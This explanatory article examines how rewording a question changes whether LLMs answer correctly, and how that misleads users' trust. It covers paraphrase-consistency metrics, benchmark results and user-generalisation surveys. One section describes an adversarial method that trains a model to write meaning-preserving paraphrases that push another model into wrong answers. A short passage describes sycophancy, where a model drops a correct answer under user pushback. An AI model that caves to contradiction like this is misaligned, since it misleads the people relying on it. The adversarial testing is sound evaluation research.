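# How uneven competence across paraphrases misleads users about what AI can do

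## What does it mean for an AI's competence to depend on wording?

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is an AI system that learns from text and answers requests in ordinary language. The text a user gives it is the prompt. A model can answer a question correctly when it is worded one way and incorrectly when it is worded another, even if both versions mean the same thing. Most users see the answer to only one version, so they may misjudge what the model can do.

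*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which members of the British public asked chatbots about made-up medical cases. Two participants had the same case, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a bleed around the brain and an emergency. One told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, along with a stiff neck and trouble standing the light. GPT-4o advised going to the emergency room. The other described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and light that hurt the eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces both exchanges.

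Suppose one man sent both messages, a year apart. The first time, he describes his own symptoms, the chatbot tells him to go to hospital, and the doctors there confirm that he needed to come. The second time, his wife is ill. He describes her symptoms in slightly different words, and the chatbot says she should lie down. He thinks he has good reason to believe this, since the chatbot was right about the same complaint before.

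The two messages were not medically identical, since only one mentioned sudden onset, a warning sign of a bleed. But that difference does not justify the second answer, because both messages mentioned a stiff neck and pain from light, and the model did not ask how the headache had begun. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that nobody knows why such a small change had such a large effect. OpenAI has since phased out the model and says that its successors handle health questions much better.

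### Capability and reliability

A paraphrase, in the strict sense, is a rewording that asks for exactly the same thing as the original. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, gives the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". In *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), human annotators were asked whether either question could replace the other without changing the answer. The headache messages fail this test, but they would probably pass the looser one that laypeople apply, which is whether two requests look like the same request. Users base their expectations on the looser test. The term "uneven competence" therefore covers success on some requests and failure on others that users take to be equivalent or easier, whether or not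 an expert would agree.

Developers usually measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The score is the share the model gets right. Since a benchmark normally puts each question in a single wording, its score doesn't measure how the model would do with other wordings. A model is capable of answering a question if it can produce the right answer under some wording, and reliable on that question if it does so under the wordings people actually use.

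Faghih and colleagues turn this distinction into numbers. They take each question together with its paraphrases and compute two shares:

- A_any, or latent capability: the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one wording.
- A_strict, or reliable capability: the share that it answers correctly in every wording.

The reliability gap is A_any, the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording, minus A_strict, the share it gets right in every wording. If a model is asked 100 questions in five wordings each, and gets 60 right in all five, 25 right in only some and 15 right in none, then A_any is 85 per cent, A_strict is 60 per cent and the gap is 25 points. A benchmark that used one wording per question would give a score somewhere between 60 and 85, and readers couldn't tell from it which correct answers depended on the wording.

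Each extra wording a tester tries can only raise A_any and lower A_strict, so a gap of 25 points between them means little unless the reader knows how many wordings were tried. It is also somewhat uncertain whether a single success shows knowledge. Faghih and colleagues argue that it does, because a model that writes its answer freely is very unlikely to produce a correct fact or number by chance. This argument works well for a question like the capital of France, but it is weaker when the model chooses between two options, such as hospital and bed, because a guess is right half the time.

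Rabanser and colleagues use a simpler measure, prompt robustness, which divides accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. This ratio can hide changes in which tasks the model completes. Suppose a model completes 80 of 100 tasks in their original wording. In a new wording, it fails 20 of those 80 but completes the 20 it failed before. The ratio is 1, yet a user who had learned which 80 tasks to hand over would now be wrong about a quarter of them. Faghih and colleagues did find answers flipping in both directions and partly cancelling out in the total, so they follow each question separately.

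### Beliefs about where the AI fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between when an AI system is right and when its user expects it to be right. It considers a person deciding whether to accept or override the system's recommendation, such as a doctor choosing which patients to place in a costly outpatient programme. The system's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Formally, it is a function f that labels each input x and the system's output h(x) "true" if the output is correct and "false" if it is not. The person's mental model is a second function, m, that labels each case "true" if the person expects the system to be right and "false" if they do not.

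The two functions take different inputs. The mental model uses x′, the features that the person can see or thinks to look at, which may differ from the features that drive the system. Cases that differ for the system can then look identical to the person, who sees it succeed and fail for no apparent reason. Bansal and colleagues had classifiers in mind, programs that sort cases into categories, but the point applies strongly to LLMs because people read for meaning. If a model's error boundary falls between two wordings of one question, a reader who attends to the meaning sees the same question twice and doesn't notice the boundary. Bean and colleagues similarly conclude from their transcripts that sensitivity to small changes in the input makes it hard for people to form a mental model of an LLM.

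Having a mental model is different from acting on one. Reliance means acting on an AI's output, and someone may say they distrust chatbots and still follow their advice. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated systems, Lee and See (2004) distinguish misuse, in which people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, in which they reject capabilities it has. They add that reliance usually comes in degrees. A user can accept an answer as it stands, check the most important part, or treat it as a hint. According to Lee and See, trust matters most when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely, which describes LLMs well.

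Overtrust is expecting the AI to succeed more often than it does on the request at hand, and undertrust is expecting it to succeed less often. Because both depend on the request, a user who correctly believes that a model is right 80 per cent of the time on average may still overtrust it on one request and undertrust it on the next.

Uneven competence across wordings can lead some users to overestimate a model and others to underestimate it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of ten common wordings. Anna uses one of the good wordings and concludes that the model knows the subject, while Ben uses a bad one and concludes that it does not. The true chance of success with a fresh wording is about one half, so Anna expects too much and Ben too little, though each has reasoned from a real answer. Anna may later act on an error, and Ben may go without help or spend an hour on work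 the model would have done properly. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economic analysis of when people adopt such tools, Gans (2026) expects users to make both mistakes at once, handing over tasks where the model is unreliable and keeping back tasks where it is reliable.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Writers on AI often describe this unevenness as "jagged". O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the term to a paper on management consultants that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and others posted in September 2023. The paper describes a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, offered "jagged intelligence" as his own coinage. His example was that the best models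 could solve complex mathematical problems but wrongly answer which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Mollick pointed him to the earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), in The Irish Times, quotes Karpathy as also writing that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which."

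Both phrases first described differences between tasks. Gans applies the idea more finely, to prompts that differ only slightly in wording or context. Both kinds of unevenness surprise users for the same reason. Mitchell (2026) observes in *Jagged Intelligence* that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in people, but often does not in current AI. For example, someone who can explain a theorem can nearly always compare two decimals. After a lifetime among people, users make that kind of inference automatically, even about AI.

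### Other ways for answers to vary

The central case is an AI changing its answer when a question is reworded, because users have the least reason to expect this change. Three other kinds of failure look similar but have different causes.

A model may give different answers to the same prompt on different occasions, because LLMs normally pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Rabanser and colleagues score this separately from prompt robustness, as outcome consistency. For a task that succeeds in a share p of repeated runs, the score is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A system that fails every time is therefore perfectly consistent, and in one respect easier to work with than one that fails now and then. Faghih and colleagues remove the randomness by setting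 their models to respond deterministically, so any change of answer must come from the change of wording. Ordinary users don't have this control. The headache case has only one reply to each message, so chance may have played some part in the difference.

Karpathy's decimals example concerns failure on a related but different task. This isn't inconsistency in the strict sense, since the two requests have different answers. It matters here because people generalise across tasks as well as wordings, and a good answer about one tax rule leads them to expect a good answer about the next. Some tests combine related tasks with repetition. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models elementary questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged only about 86 per cent when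 they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every repetition. This shows that strong models of late 2026 are still uneven on easy material, but it doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrase, because the variants are different questions.

Lastly, a model may abandon a correct answer when the user contradicts it. Researchers treat this as a form of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and then says "Are you sure? I think it's Sydney", the second message adds an opinion rather than rewording the question. A model could answer every paraphrase of the question correctly and still change its answer after that message.

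### From an uneven model to a harmed user

The worry about wording rests on five steps. First, a model performs unevenly across requests that users regard as alike. Second, each user sees only a small sample of the model's answers. Third, the user draws a wrong conclusion from that sample about how the model will handle another request. Fourth, the user relies on the model where it fails, or declines to rely on it where it would succeed. Fifth, this causes harm because the user makes a bad decision or misses out on help.

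Each step needs its own evidence. Tests on paraphrases can establish that a model is uneven without involving any users. Users almost certainly see only a small sample of a model's answers, and Bansal and colleagues note that limits of memory shrink that sample further. But users also have other sources of information, such as published scores and general reputation, which might correct the impression they get from a handful of answers.

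Gans gives a reason to doubt that overall scores show how often users will run into a model's weaknesses. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre spans, which are safe, and 8-metre spans, which sag. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the distance on long spans. Weighted by distance, the average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In the same way, an average that counts each gap in a model's knowledge once will understate how often users land in a wide one. The calculation assumes that requests fall evenly over the whole range of tasks. People who keep to common questions, where models have the most to draw on, should land in wide gaps less often than it suggests.

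The later steps depend on what people do, so they may not happen. A user may ask the question a second way and notice that the answers conflict. The man in the example might read that his wife should lie down, believe it, and still call a doctor because the stakes are high, so that his wrong inference does no harm. Losses from undertrust are harder to observe because they consist of good answers that users would have received if they had asked.

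## How often does rewording a question change whether the answer is right?

How often rewording a question changes whether the answer is right depends heavily on the model and the kind of question. In tests of GPT-4.1, a strong OpenAI model from April 2025, rewording changed whether the answer was marked correct on about one in seven obscure factual questions, but only about one in thirty school arithmetic problems. Weaker models mostly did worse, and testers can raise the rate by searching for wordings that cause trouble.

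The problem is older than chatbots. Faghih and colleagues cite Gan and Ng, who found in 2019 that question-answering systems lost accuracy on paraphrased questions, and Elazar and others, who found in 2021 that language models often gave inconsistent answers to rephrased factual queries. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and others shifted a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points by changing only the formatting of the prompt. That was the extreme case among models that are now old, and it concerns the layout of test prompts more than the wording of ordinary questions.

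### A test of thirteen models

In July 2026 Faghih and colleagues published a test of thirteen models: four from OpenAI, two from Meta's Llama family and seven from Alibaba's Qwen family. They sampled questions from four benchmarks. SimpleQA (1,129 questions) has short factual questions, many of them obscure, and TruthfulQA (511) has questions that invite common misconceptions. GSM8K (989) has school-level arithmetic word problems, and MATH-500 (152) has harder mathematics problems.

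GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases. Some instructions asked it to change the structure, for example by reordering clauses or swapping in a safe synonym, and others asked for a tone, such as formal, casual or polite. The researchers threw out any paraphrase that shared 80 per cent or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same thing as the original, and a separate language program checked that the two logically implied each other. About eight paraphrases per GSM8K question passed these checks. Five people read roughly 1,250 pairs from all four benchmarks, and their judgements agreed with the automatic ones 92 to 98 per cent of the time.

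A program graded the mathematics answers by comparing the final numbers, treating 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. For the factual questions, four models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or "not attempted", which covered replies such as "I don't know". A grade counted only if at least three of the four models agreed on it.

### How a steady average hides changing answers

The invented table below shows six questions, each in its original wording and in three paraphrases.

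| Question | Original | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B | Paraphrase C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Original accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right in their original wording, is three out of six. The model also gets three right in each paraphrase column. The score is still three out of six if each question takes the grade that most of its paraphrases receive. Anyone who saw only these averages would conclude that wording made no difference.

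The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differs from the majority grade. These grades differ on questions 3 and 4, in opposite directions, so the rate is 33 per cent. Five of the six questions are answered correctly in at least one wording, but only question 1 is answered correctly in every wording, so the reliability gap is 67 percentage points. The share of questions with conflicting grades is also 67 per cent, and it always equals the reliability gap when the only possible grades are right and wrong.

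GPT-4.1 had similar results on SimpleQA. Its accuracy was 38.3 per cent in the original wording and 38.4 per cent by majority. Yet the grade changed on 13.9 per cent of the questions, and 29.7 per cent of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting grades.

Only part of that 13.9 per cent consists of answers that changed between right and wrong. GPT-4.1 lost 11.3 per cent of the answers it had originally got right (4.3 per cent of all questions) and gained 7.2 per cent of the others (4.4 per cent of all questions), for a total of about 8.8 points. In the remaining 5 points or so, the model gave a wrong answer to one version of the question and no answer to the other. That change doesn't affect accuracy, but it matters to users because a false date, unlike "I don't know", can mislead them.

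The next table gives GPT-4.1's results on all four benchmarks, in per cent. The last column is the chance that the answers to two randomly chosen wordings of the same question receive different grades. This column comes closest to what happens when two users ask the same question in their own words.

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Majority accuracy | Mismatch rate | Two random wordings differ |
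|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 14 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 75.1 | 9.1 | 10 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 8 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 4.9 | 3 |

A user can still predict fairly well from one answer how a model will handle the same question in other words. When GPT-4.1 answered a SimpleQA question correctly, it also answered most paraphrases correctly in 89 per cent of cases. When it failed or declined to answer, that figure was only 7 per cent. On GSM8K, a right answer held up under paraphrase 98 per cent of the time. A user who sees GPT-4.1 answer a question correctly and assumes it can also answer rewordings of that question will therefore usually be right. GPT-4o, which many more people used, was less consistent. For 31.9 per cent of the SimpleQA questions it answered correctly, it did not answer most rewordings correctly.

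The reliability gap is a stricter test because a single failure among eight or nine wordings of a question counts against the model. GPT-4.1 answered 49.2 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly in at least one wording and 25.0 per cent in every wording, a gap of 24 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, the shares were 85.7 and 58.5 per cent, a gap of 27 points.

Faghih and colleagues give two different values for the share of GSM8K questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in every wording, 70.0 and 87.2 per cent. Depending on which value is right, either 26.5 or 9.3 per cent of questions were answered correctly in some wordings but not others. The higher figure fits their other results better. Two random wordings of such a question can differ in grade at most half the time, so if only 9.3 per cent of questions had mixed grades, random pairs would differ on at most about 4.7 per cent of all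 questions. The reported figure is 8 per cent. GPT-4.1 therefore probably solved only about 70 per cent of the problems in every wording, although it solved 94 per cent in their original wording.

### Larger models and step-by-step reasoning

Six of the Qwen models belong to one family, Qwen 3, and differ mainly in size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Each can answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first. Faghih and colleagues found that, on average across the four benchmarks, both greater size and reasoning made answers more consistent. The results for arithmetic and obscure facts differed greatly, though, as these mismatch rates show, again in per cent.

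| Parameters | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, reasoning | SimpleQA, direct | SimpleQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 17.7 | 12.5 | 9.1 | 28.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 11.4 | 7.2 | 21.8 | 13.7 |
| 4 billion | 5.7 | 3.8 | 20.3 | 18.8 |
| 8 billion | 4.8 | 2.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 |
| 14 billion | 3.3 | 3.1 | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| 32 billion | 4.1 | 3.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 |

On arithmetic, the mismatch rate falls steeply as models get larger, and reasoning lowers it at every size. On SimpleQA, reasoning raised the rate for four of the six models. This is probably because working through a problem can fix an arithmetic slip but can't supply a fact the model never learned. None of the models got more than 5 per cent of SimpleQA right, so nearly all the changes there were between wrong answers and no answer. Without reasoning, the smallest model looks consistent because it declined to answer 90 per cent of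 the questions. The comparison is a little rough, since fewer SimpleQA answers received an agreed grade when the models reasoned.

### Rankings hold up better than scores

A company choosing between models can tolerate some sensitivity to rewording if it hurts all of them about equally. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether it does. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then gave them to 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable.

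The stable ranking offers limited reassurance, because the models' scores were so far apart that they could drop by several points without changing most of the order. Average accuracy on the original questions ranged from 24 per cent, about what guessing among four options would produce, to 87 per cent. Six of the 34 models scored at the guessing level. Two models of nearly equal strength might still swap places, and users couldn't infer from even a perfectly stable ranking whether the next answer is right.

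### Wordings chosen to cause failure

The paraphrases so far came from a model that was only trying to paraphrase well. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead another model to answer wrongly. The first stage of training rewarded the paraphrasing model for keeping the meaning while varying the wording. The second stage rewarded it only if the other model, having answered the original question correctly, got the paraphrase wrong. A paraphrase that changed the meaning received no reward at either stage.

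The researchers then took questions that a model had answered correctly and counted how many it got wrong when given paraphrases of them. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, had 5,437 right answers on SimpleQuestions, a set of simple factual questions. It got 9.9 per cent of those questions wrong when given one paraphrase, and 26.0 per cent wrong on at least one of five paraphrases. On TruthfulQA the shares were 6.2 and 14.6 per cent. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, the shares on SimpleQuestions were 39.8 and 51.4 per cent.

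Few users write with the double negatives, nested clauses, archaic language and unusual word order that the paraphrasing model was advised to use. The 26 per cent is therefore the share of GPT-5's right answers that someone could overturn with five deliberate attempts, and the rate for people who just ask in their own way should be well below it. The figure also leaves out wrong answers that a rewording would have corrected, because the study started only from right ones.

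### How much of this is measurement error?

Even if these numbers are accurate, they could overstate how sensitive models are to wording. Some paraphrases may have changed the question, so that a different answer was correct. Graders may also have marked two equally good answers differently because one was phrased oddly.

Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter filter, which kept a paraphrase only if both GPT-4.1 mini and the stronger GPT-5 judged it equivalent. The filter's agreement with human readers rose from 92.4 to about 97.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that their findings hold, and for weak models they clearly do. For example, GPT-3.5's mismatch rate barely changed, from 12.7 to 12.8 per cent. But the rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini, so a third to a half of the better models' measured mismatch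 on arithmetic may have come from faulty paraphrases.

Chance accounts for some of the rest. Even on deterministic settings, the computers that serve a model don't reproduce their calculations exactly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured the effect by running 6,596 wordings of GSM8K problems through four models twice, with identical settings. Between 1.2 and 2.3 per cent of the outcomes changed, about equally in both directions. GPT-4.1 mini's figure was 1.2 per cent, almost as large as its remaining mismatch rate of 1.4 per cent under the stricter filter. This model may therefore have little real sensitivity to wording on this kind of problem, at least when the original wording is compared with the majority. On the factual questions in TruthfulQA, its mismatch rate was 11.1 per cent, far above the rate of change in any model's rerun of the arithmetic problems.

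A model that memorised a benchmark during training might do well on the published wording but worse on any other, so a paraphrase test would make it look less reliable than it is in everyday use. If memorisation were the whole explanation, rewording would only turn right answers wrong, but on SimpleQA GPT-4.1 gained as many right answers as it lost. Memorisation is more plausible on GSM8K, where all thirteen models averaged 3 to 6 points lower on the reworded problems than on the originals, though the drop could also come from paraphrases that garbled a condition.

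Faulty grading is harder to rule out for the factual benchmarks. One of the four graders was GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model, and a grade counted only if GPT-3.5 agreed with it. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because a program only has to read off which option the model chose, and Lunardi and colleagues found that scores fell there too. But their paraphrases have a different weakness, because the prompt told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". HellaSwag, which supplied more than a quarter of their questions, consists of unfinished passages for which the model must pick the right continuation, so a paraphrase that finished the passage would have changed the task.

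Paraphrases that change a question's meaning distort worst-of-five figures more than single-paraphrase figures, because any one of the five can produce the failure. Yu and colleagues counted a failure only when an automatic judge had accepted the paraphrase as equivalent. The judge accepted 87 per cent of first paraphrases on TruthfulQA, while people who read a sample of 100 questions accepted 83 per cent. If one accepted paraphrase in twenty really changed the question, the chance that at least one of five did so would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, though not every such paraphrase would produce a wrong answer.

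Faghih and colleagues overstate their results by calling them a conservative lower bound, because errors in the paraphrases and the grading push the measured rate up. They reason that real users vary their language more than filtered paraphrases do, and real users do leave out details, make spelling mistakes and add irrelevant remarks. The effect on obscure facts and common misconceptions is too large for the known errors to explain, but on school arithmetic with a good model the effect is small and partly due to those errors.

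### The strongest models of late 2026

GPT-4.1 and its contemporaries were no longer the strongest models when Faghih and colleagues published, and GPT-5, the newest model in the paraphrase results above, has also had several successors. The rates fall steeply from weaker to stronger models, so the best models of late 2026 probably switch from a right answer to a wrong one after an ordinary rewording less often than GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 did.

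In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google found that such models still performed unevenly on easy tasks. Their test, Humanity's First Exam, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the variants within a family differ in wording, objects or layout.

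The five best models each succeeded at least once in four attempts on every family. Their rates of consistent success averaged 85.8 per cent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the highest. Among all 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The variants are different questions, and two other features of the test further limit what it can show about paraphrase. Misreading the picture accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Repetition also lowers the score, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time on a single try, as these five roughly were, will get four independent attempts in a row right only 0.97⁴, or 89 per cent, of the time. Repetition alone would therefore produce most of the drop to 85.8 per cent, even if changes in wording and layout had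 no effect.

Repeating a task can produce a much wider gap when the work is harder. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, did on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to simulate stresses in structures. With the wording unchanged between tries, its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries at the same task was 96.5 per cent, and its chance of succeeding all three times was 77.1 per cent.

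Google's researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries, and such a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The scores therefore describe easy questions that at least one model had already failed, and models should do better on the easy questions users ask every day. The collection is still useful for understanding users, because nobody would have predicted failures that look absurd.

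### Why wording matters inside the model

A language model converts the words of a prompt into lists of numbers, which each of its layers revises in turn. The last layer produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Two differently worded sentences with the same meaning start as different numbers, and the model's design does not guarantee that they will lead to the same probabilities. The model has to learn to match them during training, and it does so imperfectly.

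On deterministic settings, the model picks the most likely answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.40 and a wrong one 0.38, a rewording that shifts these probabilities slightly is enough to reverse their order, but almost no rewording will reverse a lead of 0.95 to 0.01. This would explain why rewording changes answers more often on obscure facts, which rarely appear in training data, than on routine arithmetic.

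Yu and colleagues looked for the reversal inside Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 36 layers. They took the numbers at each layer and converted them into word probabilities, as if that layer had been the last. For a question q and a layer ℓ they then calculated

Δ = log p(right answer | q, ℓ) − log p(wrong answer | q, ℓ),

using only the first piece of each answer. Δ is positive where the model leans towards the right answer and negative where it leans towards the wrong one. In one case the right answer was "Greek", and two paraphrases of the question produced "film" and "English". With the original wording, the lean towards "Greek" grew in the later layers. With either paraphrase, the later layers swung towards the wrong word. The researchers show only a few such cases, all from one small model, and the measurement locates the swing without explaining what set it off.

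They also found no obvious feature of the wording that predicts failure. Paraphrases that turned a right answer wrong were slightly longer and more complex on average than the others, but the two groups overlapped almost completely. When the answer was wrong, the model's internal representation of the question and answer together moved further from the original. That is close to true by definition, since a wrong answer is a different piece of text.

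Faghih and colleagues suggest two mechanisms but did not test either. A rewording may send the model down a different path to the same stored fact, and one path may fail where another succeeds. Or the model may have learned to associate particular phrases with particular answers, so that a synonym triggers the wrong association. In either case, a user has no practical way to tell from the wording which version of a question will fail.

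## What do people conclude about untried requests from the answers they have seen?

When people see a model answer one question, they revise their expectations mostly for questions that look related, and a wrong answer changes their minds more often than a right one. They also tend to assume that whatever is hard for a person is hard for an AI. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 support both findings fairly well. It is less clear how badly these habits mislead people, because that depends on where a particular model fails.

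### When users choose the questions

A benchmark fixes the questions before anyone tests the model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write p(x) for the share of the test that question x makes up, f(x) for the model's answer, and t(x, f(x)) for the grade, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's score is

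Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)),

or the average grade over a set of questions that stays the same whichever model takes the test.

People who use an LLM at work choose the questions themselves. A business owner might try a model on a few jobs, decide that it summarises meeting notes well but answers clients' emails badly, and give it only the notes. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of x among the questions that people give to model f. Performance in use is then

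Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x)).

A better model earns more grades of 1, but people may also give it different questions, and this second effect can cancel the first.

Their example has two models that both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries the first model concludes that it can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that. A user who tries the second concludes that it can do mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets 100 out of 100 right and the second gets 200 out of 300. The second model is more capable, but its error rate in use is one third instead of zero.

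Its user gets 100 more right answers in multivariable calculus than the first user does, but also 100 more wrong ones in single-variable calculus. This leaves the user worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where the stronger answers everything the weaker one does but fails at least one question, and the weaker gets at least one right. Some pattern of human choices will then make the weaker model score higher. In the proof, people give the stronger model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. Real people may never choose so badly, so the theorem doesn't show how often reversals happen.

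Vafa and colleagues write b(x | f) for a person's estimate of the chance that model f will answer question x correctly. After the person has seen the model answer a different question, x′, the estimate becomes b(x | x′, f). The human generalization function is the rule that produces the new estimate. A user with a simple rule might give the model every question whose estimated chance of success is above some threshold, such as 90 per cent. They call a model well aligned with the human generalization function if people can tell from a few answers which other questions it will get right.

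### Nineteen thousand judgements

Vafa and colleagues measured the function with a survey on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person judged 15 pairs of questions. They first estimated how likely an LLM was to answer one question correctly, then saw how an LLM had answered the other and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. MMLU covers school, university and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard collects tasks that were difficult for earlier models.

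In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs, people usually did not change their estimate. This is often sensible, since a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. But it left the researchers with little data on how beliefs change, so they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and drew most of the later pairs from those it ranked highest. They repeated this over seven rounds and collected 18,480 judgements. A final test set of 492 pairs, each judged by at least eight people, brought the total to 18,972 examples. Beliefs changed on 43 per cent of the test pairs, but this figure does not show how often beliefs change in ordinary use, because the researchers had aimed for an even split.

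People's inferences were fairly predictable. Vafa and colleagues scored each prediction method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a pair of questions that changed people's beliefs above a pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. A method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. BERT, which used the text of both questions, scored 0.81, so people must have been responding to something in the questions beyond their subject. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored only 0.64, although the comparison is unfair because it was given ten examples and BERT was trained on thousands.

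In the survey, wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right ones, and BERT's predictions showed the same pattern. The researchers had BERT predict people's reactions to 10,000 random pairs of questions, once supposing that the AI had answered the first question correctly and once supposing that it had not. The average predicted probability of a change in belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

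People may change their beliefs more after a wrong answer than after a right one without being biased, because someone who already expects a model to be right learns little from a right answer and a good deal from a wrong one. The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. In one pair the researchers looked at, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change beliefs about a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to. One respondent explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

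Some of the inferences were badly wrong. In one example, respondents saw a correct answer to a puzzle in which Alice, Bob and Claire start a football match as fullback, cheerleader and left winger, then swap positions. The puzzle asks what Claire is playing at the end. After seeing the answer, respondents thought the model was more likely to solve a second puzzle, which had almost the same wording but gave Alice and Claire different starting positions and asked about Alice. Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, got the first puzzle right and the second wrong.

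The puzzles have different answers, so they are not paraphrases, but the same skill solves both, and anyone who watched a friend solve the first would expect the friend to solve the second. The researchers also give examples in which the questions are less alike. Llama-2 70B correctly identified the philosopher David Hume's view that morality rests on sympathy, then misjudged whether it is clearly wrong to stab a man in the heart or to take away a child's games for skipping school. Vafa and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such failures were.

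### Do stronger models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues' most striking claim is that a more capable model can do worse where mistakes are costly, because people trust it too widely. They tested eight models by comparing whether each one answered a question correctly (y, which is 1 or 0) with the chance that people would have given it (b). The score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

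The score is higher when people are confident in a model that answers correctly or doubt one that answers wrongly. α sets how much more wrong answers count than right ones. A person for whom errors are α times as important should use the model only when their confidence in it, b, is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50 per cent when α = 1 and 99 per cent when α = 99. The researchers averaged the scores and scaled them to lie between 0 and 1. The table gives the results for four of the eight models.

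| Confidence threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50 per cent threshold and worst at 99 per cent, where Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, came first. Vafa and colleagues attribute this to false confidence. A model that answers more questions correctly gives people more reason to expect success everywhere, including on questions it will get wrong.

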